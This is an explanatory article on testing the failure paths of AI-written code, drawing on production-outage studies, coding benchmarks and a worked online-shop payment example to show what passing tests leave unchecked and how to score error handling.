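# Testing AI-written code on its failure paths

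## Failure paths and what passing tests leaves unchecked

Failure-path testing checks what a program does when an operation it relies on fails, or when something stops the program midway. The failure path is the program's behaviour in only those cases, such as when the disk is full, a connection drops or the power goes out. Most runs of a program never enter it, but in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) traced 92% of the catastrophic failures they studied to incorrect error handling.

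Testing failure paths has become newly relevant because developers mostly judge language models that write code, and often train them, by whether the code passes a set of tests. A program can pass all of those tests and still lose track of a customer's money when a network connection drops.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who study reliability distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech treats as near synonyms. As Yuan and colleagues use the terms, a fault is the initial cause, such as a hardware malfunction, a bug or a wrong setting. An error is the abnormal behaviour a fault produces inside the system, such as an operation reporting that it could not finish. A failure is a malfunction that users or operators notice. A loose network cable is a fault, the request that times out because of it is an error, and the blank page a customer sees is a failure.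 Errors often don't lead to failures, because some have no visible effect and software handles others correctly. Programmers can't prevent every loose cable, but they can write code that handles the timeout so that the customer doesn't see a blank page.

The standard formal definition of the middle term, error, is slightly different. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, whether or not anything signals it. A wrong account balance in memory is an error in this sense. Code can respond only to a signal or to a check that someone wrote, so a wrong balance that triggers neither goes unhandled. The paper also calls a fault dormant until it causes an error. Badly written error-handling code is a good example, since it does no harm until some other fault causes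 it to run, and months of normal running give almost no evidence of whether it works.

### How an error reaches a handler

An error handler is code that runs in response to an error. Programming languages have two common ways of getting the error there.

Python code that cannot finish its work raises an exception, which interrupts normal execution. According to the Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions*, a programmer puts risky operations in a `try` clause and the handlers in `except` clauses below it, each naming a type of exception. When an exception occurs, Python skips the rest of the `try` clause and runs the first handler whose type matches. If none matches, the exception passes to the calling function, then to that function's caller, and so on until a handler matches. If none does, the program stops with an error message.

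In the Go language, a function returns an error value alongside its ordinary result, and the caller is supposed to check it before going on. The Go Blog's *Error handling and Go* contrasts this convention with throwing exceptions and "sometimes catching them". An uncaught exception stops the program, which is at least easy to notice, but if the programmer forgets to check an error value, the program carries on with whatever result came back.

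A handler can respond to an error in four ways. It can recover, as in The Go Blog's example of a web crawler that sleeps for a second after a temporary network error and then tries again. It can report the error to the caller, by raising the exception again or returning the error value, and leave the decision to code that has more context. It can stop the program. Or it can swallow the error, which means catching it and carrying on without fixing its cause or reporting it to the caller.

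Logging an error is not the same as handling it. Yuan and colleagues describe a failure in HBase, a distributed database that splits a region of a table in two when the region grows too large. HBase had already removed the old region's metadata when an unreliable file system made the split fail. The handler only logged "split failed", so the old region was gone, the new ones did not exist, and users lost their data. The developers fixed this by retrying the split. Shutting down in response to an error can be just as wrong. In the file system HDFS, a handler meant to shut down a storage node on a version mismatch also caught every other kind of exception, so a temporary fault in the central server brought down the whole cluster.

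### An order function that passes its test

Suppose a developer asks a coding model for a function that takes an order in an online shop. The function, `place_order`, has to charge the customer's card, write the order to a database and send a confirmation email. A short Python version could look like this:

```python
def place_order(customer, amount, payments, db, mailer):
    charge = payments.charge(customer.card, amount)
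    db.save_order(customer.id, amount, charge.id)
    mailer.send(customer.email, "Your order is confirmed")
    return "confirmed"
```

A normal test replaces the card processor, the database and the mail server with fakes, simple stand-ins that accept every call and keep a count:

```python
def test_place_order():
    payments, db, mailer = FakePayments(), FakeDatabase(), FakeMailer()
    result = place_order(ANNA, 40, payments, db, mailer)
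    assert result == "confirmed"
    assert payments.total_charged(ANNA.card) == 40
    assert db.count_orders(ANNA.id) == 1
    assert mailer.count_sent(ANNA.email) == 1
```

The `assert` lines are the test's oracle, the rule for judging whether the observed behaviour is acceptable. The function passes and has functional correctness, meaning that it produces the required result when inputs and surroundings are as the task assumes. But the test doesn't include a refused charge, a lost reply or a power cut, and a real shop will eventually meet all three. In *Handling system failures during payment communication*, Fisher (2017) describes how the file-storage company Dropbox deals with them, and notes that system failures during a charge, though extremely rare, can still happen several times a day at Dropbox's volume.

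A refused payment is the simplest case. At Dropbox, the card processor returns an error code, and the site tells the customer that the charge failed and asks them to try again. The result in the short `place_order` depends on how the payment library signals the refusal. If the library raises an exception, the function stops at its first line. The shop correctly saves no order, but the customer may well see a crash page instead of an explanation. If the library returns a result marked "declined", the function doesn't check the mark, so it saves the order and sends the confirmation, and the shop ships goods that nobody has paid for. Both conventions are in use, and according to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, the payment company's own libraries raise an exception or return an error value.

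A missing reply is harder to handle because the shop cannot tell whether the card was charged. The request may have been lost on its way to the processor, or the processor may have charged the card and its reply was lost on the way back. Both cases produce the same timeout. In `place_order`, the timeout raises an exception at the first line, so in the second case the customer has paid but the shop has no order. Catching the timeout and charging again can take the money twice. Fisher calls reissuing the request dangerous for this reason, even if the company later refunds the extra charge. Stripe tells developers to retry, but only with the same idempotency key, a label its servers use to recognise a request they have already received. The key makes the charge idempotent, which means that making the request twice has the same effect as making it once.

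The program can also stop between the charge and the database write, because the machine lost power or an operator restarted the server. No exception occurs, so no handler runs. The customer has been charged, but when the program starts again it has no record of the order. Dropbox's system addresses this by writing a record with the status "created" before it contacts the processor. If a record still has this status a few minutes later, the outcome of the charge is unknown, and the system can look it up with the processor. The short `place_order` writes nothing down until after the charge, so adding `except` clauses to it would not help.

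### How researchers score coding models

The usual way to score a coding model is with a test-pass benchmark, which resembles the test above. The benchmark is a set of tasks, each with a fixed test suite. The model writes a solution to each task, usually by random sampling, so the same request can produce a different program each time. A script then runs the suite on the solution and counts it as correct only if it passes every test.

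*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) set the pattern for testing on small tasks with HumanEval, a collection of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, such as summing the odd numbers in even positions in a list. An average of 7.7 tests per problem check the result. Many researchers at the time scored generated code by its textual similarity to a reference solution. Chen and colleagues argued for running tests instead, since very different programs can do the same job, and showed that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones. Tests were a clear improvement, but a function that adds up numbers in a list has hardly any failure path, because it contacts no outside service and leaves nothing half done if it stops.

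The score that HumanEval made common is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled programs passes all the tests for a problem. To estimate it, researchers sample *n* programs per problem, with *n* at least as large as *k*, count the number *c* that pass, and average over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

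The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* programs, picked from the *n*, that contain no passing program. If three of ten samples pass, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.3)<sup>5</sup> gives 0.83 for the same data, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it is biased. Their estimator avoids this bias, but it counts any program that passes the suite as correct. If the only test for `place_order` were the one above, the short version and a version that handles lost replies properly would each add one to *c*.

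*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same all-or-nothing rule to real software. The model receives a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) and the complete codebase, and has to produce a patch. The patch resolves the issue if it applies cleanly and all the associated tests pass. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change and required at least one to go from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The fail-to-pass tests check the requested change, and a median of 51 further tests per task check that older behaviour still works.

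Codebases of this size open files and call networks, so they have failure paths, and an issue may well be about one. But a SWE-bench task checks a failure path only if a developer on the project wrote a test for it. A patch that adds an outside call without an error handler passes as long as no test makes that call fail.

Later benchmarks kept the design. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists several, including SWE-bench Verified, which has more reliable tasks; versions for other programming languages; and the harder SWE-bench Pro. Benchmarks become outdated quickly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described Verified as increasingly contaminated and recommended Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported that the best models' scores on Pro's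 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation after an audit found about 30% of the tasks broken, some because their tests check too little.

Test suites are also used to train models. A unit-test reward is 1 if the model's program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and the training algorithm makes programs with high rewards more likely. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls training on such feedback a standard recipe and also studies a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed.

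### Testing the code and testing a live agent

Some researchers test how the model itself responds to faults while it is working. They study agents, which are models that carry out a task by calling tools such as a booking service or a file system. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) made one tool call per trial time out, report a missing tool, reject a renamed parameter or return a plausible wrong value. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of those with a wrong value and 26.8% of those with no injected fault. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) subjected agents to timeouts, rate limits and truncated responses in simulated settings such as travel booking, and judged them by the final state of the simulated system.

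In both experiments the model is running when the fault occurs, so it can read the error message and try something else. Code that a model wrote earlier runs without the model. If the payment reply goes missing, `place_order` can use only the handlers already written into it. An agent that recovers well from a timeout may therefore write code that does not, so a high score in Kraishan's kind of test does not show that the agent's code will recover too. The code's failure paths have to be tested directly.

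Three techniques from ordinary software engineering help with this. Coverage measurement records which lines the tests run, which shows whether they ever reach a given error handler. Mutation testing runs the tests on copies of the program, called mutants, that each contain one deliberate defect. This shows whether the tests would catch a faulty handler. Fault injection deliberately makes an operation fail, or stops the program, to show what the code does then. The short `place_order` would score well on coverage, since its one test runs every line and there is no handler to miss. It would also do well against mutants that delete a line, because deleting any of the four makes the test fail. Only fault injection would reveal the double charge or the missing order.

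## Choosing which failures to test, from studies of production outages

Even the four-line `place_order` can fail in more ways than anyone will write tests for. Each of its three outside calls can be refused, hang or return malformed data, and the program can stop between any two lines. A tester has to choose, and records of past outages show which failures have done serious damage. The study behind the 92% figure is a good place to start because it traces each failure from the first fault to the outage.

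### How Yuan and colleagues picked their failures

Yuan and colleagues studied five open-source systems that store or process data across many machines: the databases HBase and Cassandra, the file system HDFS, the data-processing framework Hadoop MapReduce, and Redis, which keeps data in memory for fast access. Companies used all five widely in production, and each was designed to survive the loss of individual machines.

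The researchers took the failures from the projects' issue trackers, keeping tickets from 2010 or later with a priority of Blocker, Critical or Major. They dropped tickets whose reporter was also the developer responsible for the fix, since those bugs had probably turned up in testing. They then randomly sampled about 40 of the remaining failures per system, 198 in all. Two people separately examined the discussion, logs, source code and patch for each failure and then agreed on a classification. The team also reproduced 73 failures.

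A failure counted as catastrophic if it kept all or most users from normal access to the system. In practice, this meant that the whole cluster (the group of machines running the system) went down or hung, or that all or most of the users' data was lost. A bug that left too few backup copies of every data block did not count, because users could still read and write their data. Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic. Nineteen involved actual or potential data loss, 17 were unexpected shutdowns and 9 were hangs.

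### What the 92% consists of

In 44 of the 48 catastrophic failures, the original fault first produced an error that the software signalled and could have survived, such as an exception or an operating system error code, but the code that handled the error was wrong. The percentages below are from Yuan and colleagues, and the counts are calculated from them.

| What was wrong with the error handling | Share of the 48 | Approximate count |
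|---|---|---|
| It ignored the error or only logged it | 25% | 12 |
| It caught too many kinds of exception and shut down the cluster | 8% | 4 |
| It held a "TODO" or "FIXME" comment where code should have been | 2% | 1 |
| It had another fault that any test running the handler would expose | 23% | 11 |
| It had a complex bug | 34% | 16 |

Ignored errors, over-broad catches and unfinished handlers together account for 35% of the catastrophic failures. A reviewer could have spotted these without knowing how the system worked, and Yuan and colleagues built a checker, Aspirator, to find them automatically. One bug of each kind appears below, simplified and rewritten in Python:

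```python
# HBase: the old region's metadata is already gone
try:
    split(region)
except Exception:
    log.error("could not split region")

# HDFS: meant only for a software version mismatch
try:
    central_server.register(storage_node)
except BaseException:
    sys.exit(1)

# MapReduce: runs when the Resource Manager has restarted
try:
    ...  # exchange messages with the Resource Manager
except OSError:
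    # TODO
    log.error("shutting down")
```

The HBase handler is the one from the region split described in the previous section. HBase splits a region only when a table outgrows a threshold. A short test with a small table never reaches that threshold, but a tester can force a split.

The HDFS handler brought down a whole cluster over a temporary fault because it caught `Throwable`, the Java type that covers every exception. Its developers fixed this by adding a separate handler that retries after the exception that caused the shutdown. Yuan and colleagues still consider the result bad practice, because the `Throwable` handler remains and later changes to the code may raise other exceptions that it was never meant to catch.

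The MapReduce failure began when the Resource Manager, which allocates a cluster's machines to jobs, restarted. The processes managing individual jobs received an error and logged that they were shutting down, but they kept running because a developer had left a `TODO` comment where the clean-up code belonged. Jobs hung, and a user with a 4,000-node cluster had to log in to every machine to kill the leftover processes.

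Recognising the next 23% of failures took some knowledge of the system, but any test that reached the handler would have exposed them. In one, an HBase master server assigned a region to a machine that opened it and then died. The master reassigned the region to a second machine, which also opened it. When the master tried to record the first opening, it got an exception because the record already showed the region as open, and the handler shut down the entire database. This sequence of events is rare, but a tester could have exposed the failure by raising the exception artificially, because the handler responded the same way every time.

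Simply running the handler doesn't expose the complex bugs. In an HDFS example, a client with faulty memory reported that almost every block of data it read was corrupt. The central server accepted the reports without checking the stored copies and marked the blocks as unrecoverable, so every client lost access to them. Accepting such reports is reasonable when they are occasional and true. To catch this bug, a tester would have had to think of a client that sends many false ones.

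Developers had checked for the error in every case but one, an unchecked return code in Redis. The usual defect was therefore a bad handler, so the presence of an `except` clause is weak evidence that the code will cope. One reason may be that four of the five systems are written in Java, whose compiler makes programmers deal with many kinds of exception explicitly. Yuan and colleagues point out that earlier studies of file systems had found many errors that nobody checked. Python has no such compiler rule, and `place_order` has no handlers, so a tester of Python code should expect missing handlers as well as bad ones.

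### How much weight the 92% can bear

The sample of 48 catastrophic failures is small. A 95% confidence interval for 44 out of 48 runs from roughly 80% to 97%, so the large majority is well supported, but the exact percentage is uncertain. The sample is also uneven, with 21 of the failures coming from HBase and only 2 from Cassandra. But HBase alone cannot explain the result. Even if all four exceptions occurred in the other systems, bad error handling would still account for 23 of those systems' 27 catastrophic failures, or 85%.

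A more serious limit is that the figure applies only to catastrophes. Faulty error handling played a part in just 25% of the other 150 failures, and in about 80 of all 198, or two in five. Some of the difference probably comes from the definition of a catastrophe. These systems are supposed to recover when a component fails, so an outage of the whole system usually means that recovery went wrong. Yuan and colleagues cite an older study of IBM's MVS operating system in the late 1980s, which found a similar but much weaker pattern. Incorrect error recovery caused 21% of all failures and 36% of those with high impact.

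The study also leaves out every error that a program handled correctly, because people don't file tickets about those. It therefore measures the share of catastrophes that involved a bad handler, not the chance that a bad handler will lead to a catastrophe. That chance could be small, which matters to a developer who has hundreds of questionable handlers and only a week to spend on them.

One could also object that almost any code in a large system is reachable from some error handler, so nearly every bug could count as bad error handling. Yuan and colleagues reply that many of the bugs were visible in the handler itself. HDFS had only 2,652 error-handling blocks, few enough to examine. This answers the objection well for the simple mistakes, but less well for the 34% that were complex.

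Classifying failures always involves judgement. *Reflections on Software Failure Analysis* (Amusuo, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 52 failure studies and found recurring problems, some of which made the results hard to trust or replicate. Readers can check the classifications in *An Analysis of Production Failures in Distributed Data-intensive Systems* (2014), because Yuan, Luo and colleagues published their diagnosis of the failures and the steps for those they reproduced.

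### Later studies of cloud incidents

Yuan and colleagues could not test whether their finding held for the big internet companies because they had no access to the companies' internal records. Researchers at Microsoft had that access, and in *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?*, Liu, Lu and colleagues studied high-severity incidents in Azure, the company's cloud platform. Colyer (2019), in a summary under the same title, reports that software bugs caused 112 incidents in six months of 2018, about 40% of the total. Of those 112, 31% involved failures to detect or handle a fault. That is the largest category Colyer lists, but only about one in eight of all the high-severity incidents.

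The Azure figure is far below 92%, but the two studies counted different things. Liu and colleagues included every high-severity incident caused by a bug, whether or not it took down a whole service. Their 31% is closer to the 2014 study's figure of two in five for severe failures of every kind. Microsoft also injects faults before release and uses many other testing tools, so its incidents come from bugs that these tools missed.

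The Azure handlers failed in familiar ways. When one contributed to an incident, it ignored the error in 35% of cases, overreacted in 35% and had a bug of its own in 30%. But missing handlers were a bigger problem than in the 2014 study. In 43% of the fault-related incidents, a component reported an error that the rest of the system could not handle, for instance because nobody had written a handler. Most Azure code is in languages such as C#, whose compiler does not force programmers to catch exceptions. This fits the suspicion that Java's exception rules shaped the earlier result.

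Azure also had faults that never produced an error signal. A component hung undetected in 29% of the fault-related incidents, and in another 17% data became corrupt and users received wrong results. A tester who only raises exceptions would miss both kinds of fault.

Another 21% of the bug-caused incidents in Azure came from changes in data formats. In Colyer's example, a service used to report success with an empty list when a search found nothing. After an update it returned a "not found" error instead, which broke the programs that called it, even though the service and those programs each worked as their own developers intended.

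*Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) analysed the causes that Azure and Google Cloud gave for their own outages and found that configuration errors were the most common, followed by overload and network problems. Configuration errors were rare in the incidents that Liu and colleagues studied, perhaps because Microsoft's tools had already caught most of them. In any case, a configuration error can start an outage that a bad handler then lets spread.

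In *AutoARTS*, Dogga, Bansal and colleagues examined 2,051 high-impact Azure incidents and recorded every contributing factor, where earlier work had usually recorded one root cause. Over 75% of the incidents had more than one factor, and the average was about 3.6. In one case, a customer sent 60 times the load that a service could handle. The engineer who wrote the incident report blamed the load, but the service also had no limit on requests, its exception handlers had not released resources held by failed requests, and nobody had set up monitoring to catch the resource leak early.

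This weakens any claim that error handling is *the* cause of an outage, including Yuan and colleagues' 92% figure. It also strengthens the case for testing error handling, because removing one or a few factors can be enough to prevent an incident, as Dogga and colleagues observe. For example, a developer can make sure that a failed request releases its memory, even though they cannot stop a customer from sending too many requests.

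### Recent outages from the operators' own reports

On 12 June 2025, a fault in Google Cloud disrupted services around the world. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page run by Ventrata, an affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report in full. The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each incoming request is authorised and within its quota. Two weeks earlier, Google had added a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. The new code ran only after a certain type of policy change, and nobody made one during the release, so the code reached every region without ever running.

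The policy change that finally triggered it contained blank fields. Google's systems copied the change worldwide within seconds, and the new code tried to use a missing value. It had no suitable error handling, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same data and crashed again. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty code within forty. But in the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they depended on, and one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Among other measures, Google promised to make Service Control let requests through when a check fails, and to improve its testing of error handling.

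Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019 on 18 November 2025. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows. The company used that query to build a file listing the traits its bot-detection model uses to tell automated visitors from human ones. The duplicates increased the file from about 60 entries to more than the software's limit of 200.

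The code that checked this limit was written in Rust, where a function can return either a value or an error. The programmer had called `unwrap()`, which takes the value if there is one and otherwise stops the program. The check correctly returned an error for the oversized file, so `unwrap()` stopped the program. Visitors to many websites saw an error page, and restoring most traffic took about three hours.

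Some customers were still on an older version of the same software. It read the same bad file without crashing but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots turned away real people. The older version would have passed a test that checked only for crashes. Cloudflare has since committed to checking its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, and to reviewing how each part of the software responds to errors.

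A backup can fail because it never receives the signal to start, as happened in London in October 2026. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a data centre lost its only active power line while technicians had disconnected the second for repairs. The controller for the emergency generators measured voltage on the wrong side of the open switch, so it detected power on the disconnected line and left the generators off. When the batteries ran out, the building lost power, and the work that moved to neighbouring data centres overloaded them. Software can fail the same way when a health check tests whether a database server is switched on but never tries to write to it.

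Neither Google nor Cloudflare mentions AI-written code in these reports, but AI came under suspicion in a series of incidents at Amazon. Fortune (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor before someone removed the reference. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated wiki page. The Amazon incidents therefore aren't evidence about AI-written code, and neither is the 2014 study, whose systems predate coding models. These sources do show which conditions real software has to survive, whether a person or a model wrote it.

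### A working list of failures to test

The list below turns the evidence into conditions that a tester can create. The last column applies each to `place_order`.

| Failure to test | Evidence | Example in `place_order` |
|---|---|---|
| Any error that already has a handler | Running the handler would have exposed another 23% of catastrophic failures, besides the simple mistakes (Yuan and colleagues) | The processor declines the card |
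| An error of a type nobody planned for | The HDFS shutdown; 35% of faulty Azure handlers over-reacted (Colyer) | The mail library raises an unfamiliar exception |
| A service that cannot be reached | An unreachable machine played a part in 24% of all 198 failures (Yuan and colleagues) | The mail server refuses connections |
| A call that never returns | Undetected hangs were 29% of Azure's fault-related incidents (Colyer) | The processor accepts the request and goes silent |
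| A wrong result with no error | Silent corruption was 17% of the same group (Colyer); the older Cloudflare software | The processor charges the wrong amount |
| Blank, oversized or reformatted data | The Google outage (Ventrata) and the Cloudflare outage; 21% of bug-caused Azure incidents (Colyer) | The charge comes back without an `id` |
| An error halfway through several steps | The HBase region split (Yuan and colleagues) | The database write fails after the charge |
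| Starting and restarting | Starting a service played a part in 58% of all 198 failures (Yuan and colleagues); Google's slow recovery (Ventrata) | The server restarts with an order half finished |
| A change of configuration | 23% of all 198 failures (Yuan and colleagues); the leading cause in *Cloud Uptime Archive* | An operator replaces the payment key |
| Overload or an exhausted resource | The second most common cause in *Cloud Uptime Archive* | The database has no free connections |

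The percentages come from different groups of incidents, so they can't be used to rank the rows. The effort of testing a failure and the harm it could do are better guides. Errors that already have handlers are a sensible first choice because they are easy to find in the code, and because simple mistakes and faults that any run of the handler would expose together made up 58% of the catastrophic failures. Next come the operations that could leave money or data in an inconsistent state, which in `place_order` means everything after the charge.

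Configuration tests should include valid settings as well as mistakes. In the 2014 study, most of the configuration changes that led to failures were valid and turned on rarely used features. Google Cloud describes a similar case from February 2026, when a configuration change to a safety filter exposed code that certain requests could disrupt, and customers of its Gemini models got errors for two hours.

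Teams can extend the list with incidents from systems like their own. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) collects 950 public incident reports from Atlassian, GitHub, Azure, Google Cloud and Google Workspace, with 911 identified root causes. It is designed to test how well AI systems diagnose incidents, but developers can also search it for, for example, every outage that began with a full disk.

Most of these tests do not need a large installation. Yuan and colleagues judged that a unit test, which runs a small piece of a program by itself, could reproduce 153 of the 198 failures (77%). None of the failures depended on the contents of a user's data, and 98% needed no more than three machines.

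One example is an HBase failure that lost data. A machine dropped off the network, and the master server, assuming it had failed, recovered the data from its log. The machine then came back, started a new log and accepted more writes, but the master moved the region (a range of a table's rows) to another server using only the old log. The unit test for this failure starts three processes in place of three machines, triggers these events in the same order and counts the writes that survive.

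The 77% figure benefits from hindsight, since the researchers already knew from the tickets which events to recreate. They also reproduced only 73 failures themselves, so they judged at least 80 of the 153 just by reading the tickets and code. The share was lowest for Redis, at 58%, because its unit-test framework could issue commands but not simulate a machine failing. In the other systems, the failures that a unit test couldn't reproduce mostly depended on a particular operating system or library version, or on the exact timing of threads running at once.

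## Defining correct behaviour under failure and scoring it

A tester who makes the mail server refuse connections still has to decide what `place_order` should do when that happens. By then the customer has paid and the order is in the database, so the function could report success, report success with a warning, or raise an exception. The developer's request doesn't specify which is correct because, like most task descriptions, it covers only the case where every operation works.

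The oracle problem is the difficulty of reliably judging a program's output. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, suggest asking what one would cite to defend a verdict. For an ordinary test, the answer is usually the task description. On a failure path, an evaluator often must cite something else, and reasonable people may choose differently. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the common assumption that each system has a single true oracle, because one engineer's oracle may differ from another's.

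### Three sources for an oracle

Nearly every program should avoid losing data, repeating a charge or inventing a value that it failed to obtain, and it should report to its caller any error that it could not repair. In *Safe by Accident*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) tested for properties of this kind. They stopped model-written programs midway, ran them again and inspected the data. A program behaved correctly if it never left the data half-updated and the second run repeated no work. Because this test checks the result rather than how the code is written, it applies the same standard to different designs.

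Even such general properties need detailed rules. Two people judged 48 of the test's verdicts without seeing its evidence, and both agreed with 43 of them. The other five depended on how the rules were read. Four involved a leftover file that no database record pointed to, and one involved a duplicate email. An evaluator should settle cases like these before looking at any model's results.

General properties miss whatever is particular to a product, such as whether the shop should ship an order whose confirmation email failed. They can also unfairly penalise code that had no way to satisfy them. Mahmud and colleagues didn't check for double counting in their page-view counter, the one task where code could not recognise a repeat. `place_order` has the same problem. It receives a customer and an amount but no order number, so it cannot distinguish a retry from a second order for the same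 thing. A fair task would supply an order number and state that the payment library accepts an idempotency key.

Requirements are easier to defend when the task states them. In *Safe by Accident*, one version of each task asked for code that keeps data consistent after a crash and is safe to run again, so an unsafe solution failed to do what the prompt asked. Requirements can also be given as tests. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) gives the model existing code along with tests of how it should signal errors, and asks it to add the missing checks and exceptions.

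Stated requirements leave out every failure that their author didn't think of, and testing against them shows little about what a model does when the prompt doesn't mention failure. Such tests can also penalise trivial differences if they are stricter than the prompt. *DualGauge* (2025), a benchmark of security and functionality, includes an audit of failed solutions. In 14 of the 15 functional failures, the fault was in some detail of the expected interface, such as the class of exception raised, rather than in the computation. If a task never names an exception class, a test of `place_order` should accept any clear signal that the card was declined.

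The third source is a reference solution, usually written by a person. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code*, compared the output of four small models with the original code for 230 Java tasks and judged 43.1% of it less robust. They extracted the elementary conditions, such as `x > 5`, from both programs. If *A* is the set of conditions in the generated code and *B* the set in the reference, their index is

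$$\text{RRI} = \frac{|A \cap B| + \alpha\,|A \setminus B|}{|B|} - 1$$

With α set to 1, the numerator adds the conditions that the two programs share to those found only in the generated code, which gives the total number of conditions in the generated code. Any extra condition therefore raises the score, whether or not it is useful. A program that protects its data with a database transaction would lose points if the reference used two `if` statements instead. The 43.1% is better read as a difference in coding style than as a measure of how the programs behave.

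A fairer comparison runs the AI-written program and the reference program under the same failure and compares the states they leave. But the reference shows only one acceptable outcome. After a failed database write, for example, refunding the customer and completing the order later could both be right. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators who check final states list every state a successful run could reach.

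Reference solutions are more useful for checking the test itself. Before each round of experiments, Mahmud and colleagues ran their test on 58 programs whose correct verdicts they knew, including 22 that were deliberately unsafe. The unsafe programs matter because an oracle can contain bugs too. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an AI-written operating system, reports 12 defects in the oracles. One test wrote and read an array with the same wrong formula, so it passed even though the compiler was broken.

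An evaluator can combine general properties that apply to every task, stated requirements that define choices specific to the product, and reference solutions that show the test accepts good programs and rejects bad ones.

### Stopping, recovering or offering less

The properties do not determine whether a program should stop visibly, recover and finish the work, or continue with reduced service. Engineers have argued about this choice for decades.

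The case for stopping goes back to Jim Gray, who studied failures at Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) wanted each part of a program to be *fail-fast*, meaning that it either works correctly or detects the fault, signals failure and stops. He distinguished reliability (not doing the wrong thing) from availability (doing the right thing in time). Fail-fast code protects reliability by stopping before a bad value can spread, but something else has to take over or try again to keep the service available. Gray conjectured that a second try usually works, because most bugs that survive into production depend on rare conditions that have passed by the time the program restarts.

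In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) describe programs that have no separate shutdown procedure. The only way to stop a crash-only program is to crash it, and the only way to start it is to run its recovery code. Since a program has to survive crashes anyway, they saw little reason to maintain a second way of stopping it. The design also exercises the recovery code at every start.

A program can recover from a crash by restarting and retrying only if it keeps important data in a store that survives crashes and knows which operations it can safely repeat. In Candea and Fox's scheme, the system reissues a failed request if it is idempotent. For other requests, it can undo the work, compensate for it or tolerate the inconsistency that a retry causes. If no component can safely resubmit the request, the error passes up the chain of callers until it reaches the user.

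Stopping with a visible error is not always enough. If the database write in `place_order` fails, an exception alerts the caller but doesn't refund the customer. A tester has to check the state the function leaves behind as well as the error it reports.

Reduced service suits operations that the user can do without. In *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies*, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a shop's front page that draws on several systems. If the recommendation system fails, the page should still show everything else. AWS calls the choice as much a business matter as a technical one, and suggests that for payments consistency may matter more than staying available. Somebody also has to be able to see that the service is reduced. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-generated code, lists "graceful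 degradation without disclosure" among the ways such code fails quietly. A made-up delivery date, shown because the real one was unavailable, is an invented value rather than reduced service.

### Too little handling and too much

The short `place_order` has too little error handling, but adding more can also cause harm. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes an outage at Amazon's shop around 2001. The website had begun to show a shipping speed beside each product. A cache on every web server supplied the speeds, because the database could not keep up with the traffic. Developers had written a handler that queried the database directly if a cache failed. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every web server then queried the database, which locked up and took down the whole website as well as Amazon's warehouses. Without the handler,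 customers would only have missed the shipping speeds.

Retries can be excessive as well. *Fail Fast, Fail Often* considers a function that copies a file and keeps retrying for an hour before it gives up. The calling program may have access to another server that could supply the file at once, but it can't switch to that server while the function is still retrying. Input checks can also cause failures. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a defensive programming prompt with a warning that a check that rejects a valid case is a new bug.

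So an evaluator can't score robustness by counting handlers, retries or checks. The tests have to penalise both kinds of mistake. Tests with valid inputs catch checks that are too strict, and limits on time and the number of outside calls catch endless retries. The table applies this to `place_order`, assuming the task supplies an order number and a payment library with idempotency keys and refunds.

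| Failure | Acceptable outcomes | Too little handling | Too much or misplaced handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The processor declines the card | No order and no email; the caller learns why | Saves and confirms an unpaid order | Keeps retrying a card that the bank has refused |
| The reply to the charge is lost | Retry with the same key, or record the payment as uncertain and look it up later | The customer may have paid, but the shop has no record | Charges again without a key |
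| The database write fails after the charge | Refund and report the error, or keep a lasting record and finish later | Raises an exception and leaves the payment without an order | Catches the exception and returns "confirmed" |
| The mail server is down | The order stands; the email waits in a queue, or the caller learns that it was not sent | An exception makes the customer think the order failed | Cancels a valid, paid order |
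| The program dies after the charge | After a restart, one charge with one order, or a full refund | The payment stays without an order | The restart repeats the charge |

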